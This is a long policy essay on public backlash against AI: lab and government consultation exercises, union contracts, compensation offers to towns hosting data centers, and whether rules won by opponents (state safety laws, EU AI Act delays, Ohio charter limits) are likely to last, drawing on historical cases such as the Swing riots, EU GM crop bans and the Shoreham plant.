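The most ambitious form of public participation is the citizens' assembly, in which organisers choose ordinary people by lottery, give them time and expert advice, and ask for recommendations. In 2019, two small assemblies, called citizens' juries, met in Manchester and Coventry, with 36 members in all, to consider when an AI system should have to explain its decisions. The jurors mostly thought accuracy mattered more than explanation in medical uses. Britain's data protection regulator drew on their conclusions in its guidance the following year.

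In early 2024 the Belgian government invited 60 randomly chosen people to spend three weekends discussing what the European Union should do about AI. Their advice could hardly affect the EU's AI Act, because negotiators had agreed on its content the previous December.

AI labs have tried quicker methods. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran Collective Constitutional AI, which asked about 1,000 Americans what principles a chatbot should follow. Participants suggested principles and voted on other people's. The organisers turned the most widely supported ones into a written constitution. About half of it overlapped with the one Anthropic already used. Anthropic then trained one small model on each version. The model trained on the public's version was about as good as the other at language and mathematics and showed less social bias.

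So public input did not make the model worse, but Anthropic kept control of writing the principles. In 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disabled people, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution, which its staff wrote with comments from outside experts.

OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme began in May 2023 with ten grants of $100,000 for teams to design ways of consulting the public. OpenAI said the results would not bind it, at least at first. It later set up a team to continue the work, and in August 2025 it reported asking more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave. It compared their answers with its own rules for the models and changed some of those rules. The public therefore had some influence, but OpenAI chose the questions and decided which answers to adopt.

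Neither company seems to have tested whether its exercise made the public more willing to accept its authority. Few people would have heard about either exercise, so a large effect is unlikely. Participants may well have been more satisfied afterwards, but 1,000 people are a tiny share of the hundreds of millions who use these models.

Research on other decisions suggests that people's acceptance of a decision depends on how they take part in it. In a field experiment in Swedish schools, Peter Esaiasson, Mikael Gilljam and Mikael Persson (2012) had classes reach a decision in different ways, and students regarded it as most legitimate when they had voted on it themselves. If the same is true of AI, an assembly of a few dozen people chosen by lottery to advise a government may do little to make decisions seem legitimate to everyone else. Organisers could try to address this by publicising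 the assembly widely and putting its recommendations to a general vote, as Ireland did before legalising abortion in 2018.

### Bargaining power

Hollywood writers obtained rules on AI by refusing to work. Their union, the Writers Guild of America, went on strike for 148 days in 2023. Under the contract that ended the strike:

- studios could not count AI-generated text as a writer's source material, which might have reduced the writer's pay and credit;
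- studios could not require a writer to use AI, though a writer could choose to use it with the studio's consent;
- studios had to tell writers if any material they handed over came from AI.

Members of the Writers Guild of America approved their 2023 contract with 99% of the vote. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck for 118 days and won a requirement that studios get an actor's consent and pay for a digital replica of the actor. Its members approved their contract with 78% of the vote, on a turnout of 38%. Critics in the union objected that a studio could refuse to hire anyone who would not consent.

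These votes are unusually good evidence of acceptance because the people subject to the rules could have rejected them and gone back on strike. But members were voting on a whole contract, including better pay, and a yes vote did not mean that they welcomed AI. When a company promoted an AI-generated "actress" called Tilly Norwood in September 2025, SAG-AFTRA condemned it and said that Tilly Norwood was not an actor.

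The contracts also bind studios, not AI labs. The writers and studios could not agree on whether companies may train AI models on old scripts, so the union reserved its right to object. Both contracts ran only until mid-2026, when the unions had to bargain over AI again.

Workers in some countries can get this kind of influence without a strike. In Germany, an employer must get the agreement of the works council, a committee elected by staff, before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides cannot agree, an arbitration panel decides. Since 2021, the council has also been able to bring in an expert at the employer's expense when the employer introduces AI.

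Consultation at work seems to go with more favourable views of AI. In 2022 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed more than 5,000 workers in manufacturing and finance in seven countries. Those who used AI were more likely to say it had improved their performance and working conditions if their employer consulted workers about new technology. Employers who consult may also be better employers in other ways, so the survey cannot show that consultation caused the more favourable views.

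### Compensation

Companies usually prefer to offer benefits, which cost money but leave them in control. Microsoft's *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026), published in January, promises that the company will:

- pay enough for electricity that its data centers do not raise local prices;
- reduce its water use and replenish more water than it takes;
- create jobs for residents, partly by training them;
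- add to the tax base for schools, hospitals and parks;
- fund AI training and local nonprofits.

Microsoft considers it "both unfair and politically unrealistic" for companies this profitable to expect the public to pay for AI's electricity. It also promises to publish water use for each region where it has data centers. That would be an improvement, but a town's residents still couldn't tell from a regional figure how much water one site uses.

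The New Republic points out that no outside body checks whether Microsoft keeps these promises. Microsoft made them in a blog post, so residents cannot sue if they think it has broken one. In a poll by the Rainey Center, an American think tank, 15% of voters thought a similar voluntary pledge by technology companies was enough, while 61% wanted Congress to make it law.

#### What people say they would accept

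The *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, surveyed about 3,200 American adults in June and found that around 65% opposed a data center in their area. It asked everyone who did not support one what one-off tax rebate for each resident would change their mind. The median answer was $10,000, but 22% would not change their minds for less than $1 million. Richer people wanted more, with a median of $50,000 among households earning over $150,000.

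The National Security Institute calculates that payments of $10,000 each would cost a developer $240 million in a county of median size. That is only 2% of what some of the biggest data centers cost to build. If people acted as their answers suggest, developers could often afford to buy majority support.

People may not act as they said they would in the survey. Myle reports in *Pennsylvania Residents Still Standing Their Ground* that residents turned down payments of $10,000 per household from the developers of a data center called Project Hazelnut. The offer was less generous than the one in the survey, since most households contain more than one resident. But it is also easier to name a price in a survey than to take money in front of neighbours who are fighting the project.

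An offer of money can reduce support. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked people in Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village, whether they would accept a nuclear waste store there, and 50.8% said yes. When they added that residents would receive several thousand francs a year, only 24.6% said yes. They argued that many villagers had been willing to do their civic duty, and that the money turned the request into a business deal. Few residents think they have a civic duty to host a data center, so developers have less support of this kind to lose by offering money.

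#### The offers to DeForest and La Pine

The developer QTS offered residents of DeForest, Wisconsin, a village of 12,000, unusually good terms for a $12 billion data center on 1,600 acres. According to Urban Milwaukee's *Why Madison Suburb of DeForest Shot Down $12 Billion Data Center Project* (2026), QTS agreed to pay property tax on at least $1.2 billion of value for 15 years, even if the site was worth less. It would also have paid $50 million for community infrastructure and protected nearby property owners and electricity customers. A researcher at the Wisconsin Policy Forum had not seen such terms in other agreements.

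Village staff in DeForest, Wisconsin, began meeting QTS in March 2025, seven months before the public heard about its proposed data center. In January 2026 the news site Wisconsin Watch reported that DeForest and other Wisconsin communities had worked on data center proposals in secret. The next day officials declared the DeForest project "no longer viable". Urban Milwaukee attributes the opposition partly to anger at this secrecy, and partly to misinformation and outright objections to data centers.

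The village estimated that under the offer, the owner of a $400,000 home would save $1,772 a year in property tax for 15 years, or about $26,600 in all. Even for a couple, that is more than the $10,000 each that the median respondent in the Virginia survey wanted, so the offer did not fail because it was too small. However, a saving spread over 15 years may tempt people less than a single payment. Urban Milwaukee also reported that the agreement got little attention during the controversy, so many residents may not have known what they were turning down.

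Residents also have to believe the offer. A developer told La Pine, Oregon, a city of about 3,200, that a data center would bring up to 200 full-time jobs. Some residents doubted the developer's promises, and they were right at least about the jobs, because the developer later reduced the figure to 50 or 60. KLCC's *A small Central Oregon town shoots down data center development* (2026) describes a city staff report that found the developer's revenue estimates differed from the staff's own by millions of dollars. In May, the council unanimously refused to pursue the land sale.

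#### Whether the objection is to the building or to AI

Compensation can work well only on people who object to a data center's effects on their area. Two surveys differ on how many people that is. Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) describes a November 2025 survey of 1,000 Americans, designed by Harvard political scientist Stephen Ansolabehere. Respondents judged a nearby data center much as they judged a car factory or a warehouse. The best predictor of their support was whether they expected it to improve or worsen the community's quality of life, which was nearly three times as important as any other factor, including electricity prices.

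The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) reports a more recent randomised experiment with the opposite result. People judged warehouses, landfills and nuclear plants on their own merits, but judged data centers by what they thought of the AI industry. A new park would do little to satisfy someone who thinks this way.

Opinion may simply have changed between the two surveys. In the Harvard survey, about 40% were in favour of a local data center and 32% were against, according to Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026). By June 2026, fewer than one in five Americans in the Virginia survey were in favour. The Virginia question mentioned AI, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the change. Other surveys also recorded growing hostility that year, including the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data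 centers rises sharply*. Promises like Microsoft's did not stop this, though many respondents had probably never heard of them.

Setting conditions on data centers may still win over undecided people. In ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026), a July survey for a group that campaigns for AI regulation, 58% of registered voters would let a project proceed if it disclosed its electricity use, paid for all the grid infrastructure it needed and underwent public review. Only 24% would stop it. The split was much closer in Third Way's *What's in It for Me?*, where 43% favoured and 41% opposed data centers in their state that used no water and did not raise bills. ARI's added conditions of disclosure and public review may explain some of the difference, but people also find it easier to "allow" a project that meets its requirements than to say they support one.

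#### Community benefits agreements

A community benefits agreement turns a developer's offer into a contract. Developers of arenas and transit lines have signed such agreements for decades. In 2001, a coalition of neighbourhood groups and unions in Los Angeles obtained local hiring, affordable housing and parks from the developer of an entertainment district in return for supporting the project.

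Data center developers were late to sign agreements with local communities. Marketplace's *Can communities and data centers find common ground?* (2026) reports that Lancaster, Pennsylvania, signed one of the first major ones in late 2025. The Federation of American Scientists called its September 2026 analysis of eight signed agreements the first of its kind, so it is too early to know whether they make residents more accepting. In the Rainey Center poll, however, 66% of voters would require an agreement before construction begins.

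Who signs an agreement with a developer can affect whether residents accept it. The Los Angeles coalition could enforce its contract itself, whereas in Lancaster the city signed. Residents who distrust the council may see its agreement as another deal made without the public.

### When participation is only a show

In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), the American planner Sherry Arnstein made the classic objection to public participation. She had watched officials consult poor neighbourhoods about redevelopment and then do what they had already planned. She wrote that participation without a redistribution of power is "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless". It may even make things worse, because officials can then claim that they consulted everyone.

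One way to apply the objection is to ask what happens if the participants say no. If OpenAI's 1,000 respondents had rejected its rules, OpenAI could have kept the rules anyway. Anthropic could have done the same after its exercise, and the Belgian panel could only give advice. These exercises may have improved some decisions, but they could not give the companies a right to decide. Abiri sees this limit in company procedures generally.

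Participation can be worthwhile even when it gives people no power. The British juries had no formal power, but a regulator used their conclusions. The experiment by Lind and colleagues also showed that people can value a chance to comment even if it changes nothing, at least when they have little at stake.

The objection does not apply to the Hollywood contracts, because writers and actors could stop most American film and television production until the studios agreed to terms. It mostly does not apply to German works councils or local referendums either. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that residents voted against data centers in November. A community benefits agreement also avoids the objection if residents or their council can still refuse the project when they negotiate. Kenilworth has much less to withhold, because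 construction had begun before the council considered a long-term tax deal. The objection applies fully to Microsoft's promises.

Sweden's search for a place to bury nuclear waste suggests that companies can do better by giving people the power to refuse than by only consulting them, even though people often use that power. Swedish municipalities can veto such a site. When voters in the northern municipalities of Storuman and Malå rejected further investigation in the 1990s, the waste company left. It kept searching, and in 2020 the council of Östhammar, north of Stockholm, voted 38 to 7 to accept the site. Residents there could study the plans for years, knowing that the company had accepted refusals elsewhere. They already lived near a nuclear power station that employed many of them, so a town with no connection to AI might be harder to persuade. The comparison is also limited because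 Östhammar's veto covered a site, and no AI lab has offered the public a comparable right to refuse a model.

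## Whether backlash produces lasting rules

By the time Östhammar's council voted to accept the waste site, the town's right to refuse had outlasted several Swedish governments. Most of what opponents of AI have won is less than two years old, and some of it depends on one official's signature. It makes sense to call a rule lasting if it passes three tests:

- It survives a change of government. A new American president can cancel a predecessor's executive order on the first day in office, whereas repealing a law takes a vote of both houses of Congress.
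- Most people obey it without constant force. A mass movement got Prohibition into the US Constitution in 1919, but so many Americans went on drinking that the country repealed it in 1933.
- Later amendments do not hollow it out. In 1986 Congress abolished many tax breaks in return for lower rates. Later Congresses never repealed the reform, but they passed so many new tax breaks that much of its purpose was lost, as the political scientist Eric Patashnik describes in *Reforms at Risk* (2008).

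A bad rule can pass all three tests, so durability is no evidence that the people who fought for the rule were right.

### How opposition strengthens or weakens a rule

Patashnik found that reforms last when they create groups with a reason to defend them. After Congress deregulated American airlines in 1978, it closed the agency that had set their fares, and airlines reorganised their routes and prices around the new freedom, so going back would have been expensive. A law that made AI labs hire outside auditors could similarly create a profession that would lobby against its repeal. Repeal is also riskier for politicians when voters can see what they would lose, such as a cap on what data centers add to their electricity bills.

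Opposition can also weaken the rules it wins. When a policy's supporters and opponents end up in different parties (partisan sorting, to political scientists), the opponents' party has a reason to scrap the policy if it wins the next election. Campaigners may also choose a mostly symbolic target. Murray Edelman argued in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964) that a new law often reassures the public enough that it stops watching, while the industry keeps bargaining over how officials apply the law.

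Public attention tends to fade. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described how people discover a problem, become alarmed, learn what it would cost to solve, and move on to another. He also observed that the agencies and programmes created during the alarm usually outlive it. If he was right, the rules that opponents of AI get into law while voters are angry matter more than how long the anger lasts.

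### The Swing riots of 1830

English farm labourers used to spend the winter threshing, or beating grain out of its husks by hand. This work supplied up to half of their winter income until farmers began to buy threshing machines. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began to riot, often in the name of an imaginary leader, Captain Swing. More than 3,000 riots followed across 45 counties, and rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of that year.

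In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) used data on 9,674 parishes to show that the machines were an important cause of the riots. They used newspaper advertisements and farming surveys to find where the machines had spread. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with machines and 13.6% of those without.

Farmers who feared riots may have avoided buying machines, which would distort this comparison, so Caprettini and Voth also compared parishes by soil type. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with heavy clay had fewer machines and fewer riots in 1830, although they had not had less unrest before the machines spread. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The estimated effect of each extra machine is about 0.4 more riots in a simple comparison and more than six with the soil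 method. The records of machines are also incomplete, since only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines had appeared in the advertisements.

Machines had about a third as much effect on rioting in the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing town as in the other half, probably because labourers near towns could find other work. Machines had more effect where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers once kept animals. Caprettini and Voth regard both findings as suggestive.

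The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences; 19 people were executed. No law ever restricted threshing machines. In *Captain Swing* (1969), the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé argued that many southern farmers were slow to bring the machines back. But this informal ban depended on the farmers' fear of arson, and by mid-century steam-powered threshing machines were spreading.

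The riots helped to bring about a lasting reform, though not one the labourers had rioted for. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found in 2015 that places near the riots became more likely to elect members of Parliament who favoured widening the vote. Parliament passed the Great Reform Act in 1832, and no later government reversed it. But in the countryside the Act gave the vote to better-off tenant farmers, the kind of people who bought threshing machines. Most farm labourers did not get the vote until 1884, and a new Poor Law in 1834 made it harder for them to get help when they had no work.

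### Genetically modified crops in the EU

In the late 1990s, protests against genetically modified (GM) food led large European supermarkets to remove GM ingredients from their own-brand products, according to Murphy and Levidow. The EU stopped approving new GM products after October 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared they would block approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and on tracing ingredients. No law imposed this moratorium, and the EU denied that it existed.

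The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the EU's moratorium on approving biotech products at the World Trade Organization in 2003. According to *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, a case history from the Office of the US Trade Representative, the judges ruled in 2006 that there had been a moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003 and that it had broken trade rules by causing "undue delays". They also found that several countries had banned approved products without a proper risk assessment. In 2008 the United States asked for permission to retaliate, then agreed within weeks to suspend the request.

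By the time of the ruling, the EU had adopted its labelling and tracing rules and was approving some products again. The national bans were harder to justify. World Grain reports that the EU's food safety agency had judged several of them scientifically unjustified, but that the European Commission let them continue.

In March 2015 a new EU directive gave these bans a firmer legal basis. It let governments forbid farmers to grow an approved GM crop for reasons other than those in the EU's environmental risk assessment, according to the European Parliament's *Genetically modified organisms (GMOs)* (2015). Governments no longer had to argue that the crop was dangerous and could instead cite, for example, their farming policy or the effect on rural life. Nineteen countries opted out for all or part of their territory.

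The opt-outs have survived many changes of national government and have needed little enforcement. BVL's *National prohibitions*, a page from Germany's food safety office, reports that when Germany asked companies to exclude its territory from their pending applications, none objected. The companies had little to gain from objecting, because few German shops would have sold the crop.

Amendment is a harder test of whether rules last. On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament approved new rules for plants made with newer methods such as gene editing. According to the European Union, plants with limited changes that ordinary breeding could also produce will be treated much like conventional plants, unless they tolerate herbicides or produce insecticide. More heavily modified plants stay under the old rules, and ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture*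 notes that governments may still ban farmers from growing them. Meunier (2026), in *The deregulation of the GMO/NGT adopted in Strasbourg*, objects that plants in the exempt group will need no authorisation or risk assessment, and no label except on the seed. The rules for older GM crops therefore remain intact but will cover a shrinking share of plant breeding.

Opponents of GM food got much of what they wanted, since Europe grows few GM crops and shops must label GM food. But European farmers still feed their animals large amounts of imported GM soya, and the meat and milk from those animals need no label.

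### The Shoreham nuclear plant

The Long Island Lighting Company announced a nuclear plant in 1965 and expected to spend at most $75 million. It eventually spent $5.6 billion on the plant, which was at Shoreham, on the north shore of Long Island, New York. Many residents doubted that people could leave the island quickly enough if there were an accident.

Counties have no power over reactor safety, which is a federal matter, but the federal regulator wanted an evacuation plan that would normally involve local officials. The New York State Comptroller's *Disposition of the Shoreham Nuclear Power Plant* (1996) describes how Suffolk County withdrew from the planning in 1983. Federal officials eventually tested and approved the company's own plan without the county and gave the plant a full licence in April 1989.

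The licence came too late, because the company had already agreed to hand the plant to the state. The Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening* reported that the state would pay $1 for it and the company would get guaranteed rate increases of 5% a year for three years. The plant was the first completed American nuclear plant to close before it opened. Richard Kessel, a former head of the state authority that took it over, told the Long Island Press that without this deal the plant would have operated.

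The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that Governor Mario Cuomo wanted the Shoreham nuclear plant destroyed so that nobody could revive it. Workers finished dismantling it in December 1994, days before Cuomo left office. After that, neither his successor nor a later amendment could reopen the plant.

The victory did not give other communities the same power. Federal regulators changed their rules in 1987 so that they could license a plant without local help. Massachusetts refused to take part in evacuation planning for the Seabrook plant, just across the border in New Hampshire, but the plant opened in 1990 and still runs.

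Closing Shoreham addressed the fear of an accident but not the anger about cost. The state's utility regulator made shareholders absorb $1.4 billion of the cost, and customers had to pay most of the rest. According to the New York State Comptroller, the average household paid an extra $424 in 1994 for a plant that had never supplied it with power. Decades later, The Bond Buyer reported that the debt was still helping to keep Long Island's electricity bills among the highest in the country.

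These three cases are too few and too unusual to generalize from, but in each the lasting result depended on what the opponents' allies had the legal power to do. Members of Parliament could widen the vote, European governments could refuse a crop, and New York could buy a power station, though none of them controlled the technology as a whole.

### How easily AI rules can be undone

The rules that now apply to AI companies differ greatly in how many people would have to agree to end them.

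| Rule | What it would take to undo it |
|---|---|
| Safety laws for the most powerful models in California, New York and Illinois | A vote of the state's legislature, or a federal law that overrides all three |
| Federal review of models before release | A decision by the president |
| The EU's AI Act | A proposal by the Commission that the European Parliament and most member governments approve |
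| A limit on data centers in an Ohio city's charter | Another vote by the city's residents, or a state law that overrides the charter |

#### Federal preemption of state laws

After the Senate rejected a federal ban on state AI laws in 2025, the Trump administration tried to override those laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the attempts. In a December 2025 executive order, the administration set up a group of government lawyers to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, proposed a statement that federal law already overrides conflicting state laws such as Colorado's.

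None of this is a statute, and the administration was slow to carry it out. In May 2026, National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reported that the Commerce Department's overdue list of onerous laws had stalled. By the end of November, the courts had not settled whether the administration's theory is right.

Colorado weakened its own AI law without Congress requiring it to. The 2024 law would have required companies to take reasonable care that systems used for decisions such as hiring and lending did not discriminate. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. The privacy group EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may not have been the main reason for the change, since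 Polis had worried about the law from the start.

Congress could do more, because a federal law can override every state at once. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the bill would have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI models, though not how people use them. In return, the largest developers would have had to publish safety plans and undergo independent audits every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

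The audits and the freeze on state laws would both have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. This arrangement might have made the audits more durable than most rules with expiry dates, because companies that wanted to keep the freeze would have had a reason to support renewing the whole package. Unions and consumer groups still opposed the draft. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours.

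Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into separate bills. The one on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act, would move the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Since the election Trahan has been rewriting it around "floor preemption", which would make the federal rule a minimum, like the federal minimum wage, and let states keep stricter rules. Lawyers would probably argue for years over whether particular state rules are stricter than the federal rule or just different from it.

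Delay by Congress in preempting state AI laws favours the states. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank sceptical of regulation, said in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption". Each new state law gives more officials, lawyers and campaigners something to defend.

None of the three states with AI safety laws has had a governor of another party since passing them. Companies' compliance is also weak evidence that the laws will last, because California's mostly requires large developers to publish safety plans, which several had already promised to do. Compliance with a law that made a lab delay a profitable model would be much stronger evidence.

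#### Model review by executive action

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful AI models to share their safety test results with the government. Trump cancelled the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

The testing staff fared better. That June the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which kept testing models. This fits Downs's observation that agencies outlive the alarm that created them. But FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* points out that Congress has never authorised the center, so a president could close it without Congress's approval. The June draft of the act would have written the center into law with $100 million a year.

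Trump's order of June 2026, which invites labs to submit models before release, is as easy to cancel as Biden's was. So are the government's plans for enforcing the White House Accord. The reviews are voluntary, but the Commerce Department showed that same month that it could make Anthropic withdraw two models. Because the government keeps the terms of the reviews secret, outsiders can't tell how willingly the labs cooperate.

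#### The EU's postponement

The EU amended its AI Act before some of the law's main duties had begun, even though a statute shared by 27 countries should be much harder to undo. These duties require makers of "high-risk" systems to manage risks, keep records and make human supervision possible. Such systems include software that screens job applicants, decides who gets a loan or marks exams.

Companies were due to start meeting most of these duties in August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices, as the National Law Review reported that month.

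The Commission justified the delay by saying that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Critics saw it as a concession to industry, because in 2025 the heads of more than 40 large European companies had asked for a two-year pause. Both accounts can be true. Whatever the reason, the delay means that the new duties will not protect a job applicant whom a badly designed system rejects in 2027.

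So far, the postponement has not hollowed out the law. The duties remain in it, and the Commission's powers over general-purpose models started on time in August. The same amendment also banned apps that make fake nude images of people, from 2 December 2026. That ban responded to a specific public outcry over an easily understood harm. The high-risk duties have fewer obvious defenders, because most people never learn that a high-risk system was used to assess them. A second postponement would be a much worse sign, since the Commission could hardly blame missing standards again.

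### The new Congress and the parties

Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes an agenda consisting mostly of investigations. Likely subjects include the labs' disclosure of safety incidents, federal agencies' use of AI surveillance and chip exports to China. Senator Ed Markey joked that Democrats would need "to plant new forests" for all the subpoenas. Hearings can bring out facts that later support a law, but they don't create rules by themselves.

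Democrats have not agreed on how to write such a law. Some want a special committee on AI, but several incoming committee leaders oppose one because it would take over part of their work. Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act would expand safety incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Leadership Now Project, a business group, wants the government to be able to halt the release of catastrophically risky models.

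Democrats can't pass any of this alone, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and they would have to win over at least four Republicans. Trump can also veto bills until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Needing Republican votes will frustrate Democratic voters, but a law that passes with them is more likely to survive the next Republican majority. Obernolte had not accepted Trahan's changes by the end of November. The House's new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members from both parties, may be a better place to find Republican votes.

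States will probably act sooner. Democrats now hold 30 governorships and have gained full control of six more state governments. But the laws they pass will be easier to repeal wherever control later changes hands.

Voters' confidence has also started to follow party lines. Pew Research Center surveys show that since a Republican replaced a Democrat in the White House, Democrats have become more likely than Republicans to doubt that the government can regulate AI effectively. The parties have also diverged on whether companies will develop and use AI responsibly. In 2024, 59% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans doubted that they would. By 2026, the share had risen to 65% among Democrats and fallen to 53% among Republicans.

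Two surveys are not enough to show that the change of president caused these shifts. If it did, a Democratic victory in 2028 would probably raise Democrats' confidence and lower Republicans', and an AI regulator would have to regain the trust of a different party's voters after each transfer of power. Most voters in both parties lacked confidence in both years, so a president who closed the testing center would disappoint few people. Rules that depend less on trust in current officials should last longer. Examples include fixed deadlines for reporting incidents, published criteria for reviews, and a right for states or injured people to sue.

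Demand for AI rules seems less partisan than confidence in the people who apply them. Lundgren and Tallberg found that neither political ideology nor trust in government predicted whether people in the seven countries they studied wanted AI regulated. Axios notes that potential Republican presidential candidates such as Ron DeSantis and Josh Hawley have become more critical of AI, while Democrats are split between business-friendly politicians and progressives. Unions could provide the lasting support that AI rules need, because they have members, money and contracts to protect, whichever party is in power. They would defend rules on surveillance and job losses much more readily than limits on data centers, which many of their members build.

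### Whether data center rules reach the models

The limits that voters adopted in November may be the most durable rules that opponents of AI have won. Ten Ohio cities and villages, for example, put them into their charters, where a later council can't repeal them by its own vote. Of the rules opponents have won, these also have the least to do with what an AI model does. Ruddock describes measures that set zoning rules, reverse rezoning decisions or amend city charters. None of these governs how a lab tests a model or when it must hold one back, and a lab that can't build in Ohio can train the same model in another state or country.

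On this view, which is close to Andy Masley's, data centers are the kind of symbolic target Edelman described. Shoreham is also a discouraging precedent, because closing it did not make any other American reactor safer.

Control over data centers may give some power over AI models, because labs cannot train or run large models without them. Suffolk County could not regulate a reactor's safety, so it used its role in evacuation planning to oppose the plant, which never opened. In 1983 the Supreme Court let California block new nuclear plants for economic reasons, although only the federal government could regulate their safety. If Congress bars states from regulating how companies build models, control over land, water and electricity will be among the few powers states have left over AI. That could lead even people who mainly fear the models to fight data centers.

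That power can affect the models in two ways. If enough places refuse, labs will get computing power later, which gives governments more time but doesn't make the models any safer when they arrive. Officials could instead trade permission to build for rules on models, as the Sanders bill would do nationally. A town has too little to offer for that trade. A large state such as Texas might have enough, but the laws its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has asked for would not cover AI models.

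So far, the rules that opponents of data centers have won do not address the risks of AI models. The opponents' best chance of winning rules that do is through the politicians they helped elect, some of whom, like Michigan's Abdul El-Sayed, also want federal regulation of the industry. Bills lapse at the end of each Congress, so the FRONTIER Act will need sponsors and votes again in 2027. Those votes will show whether politicians who campaigned against data centers are also willing to regulate AI models.
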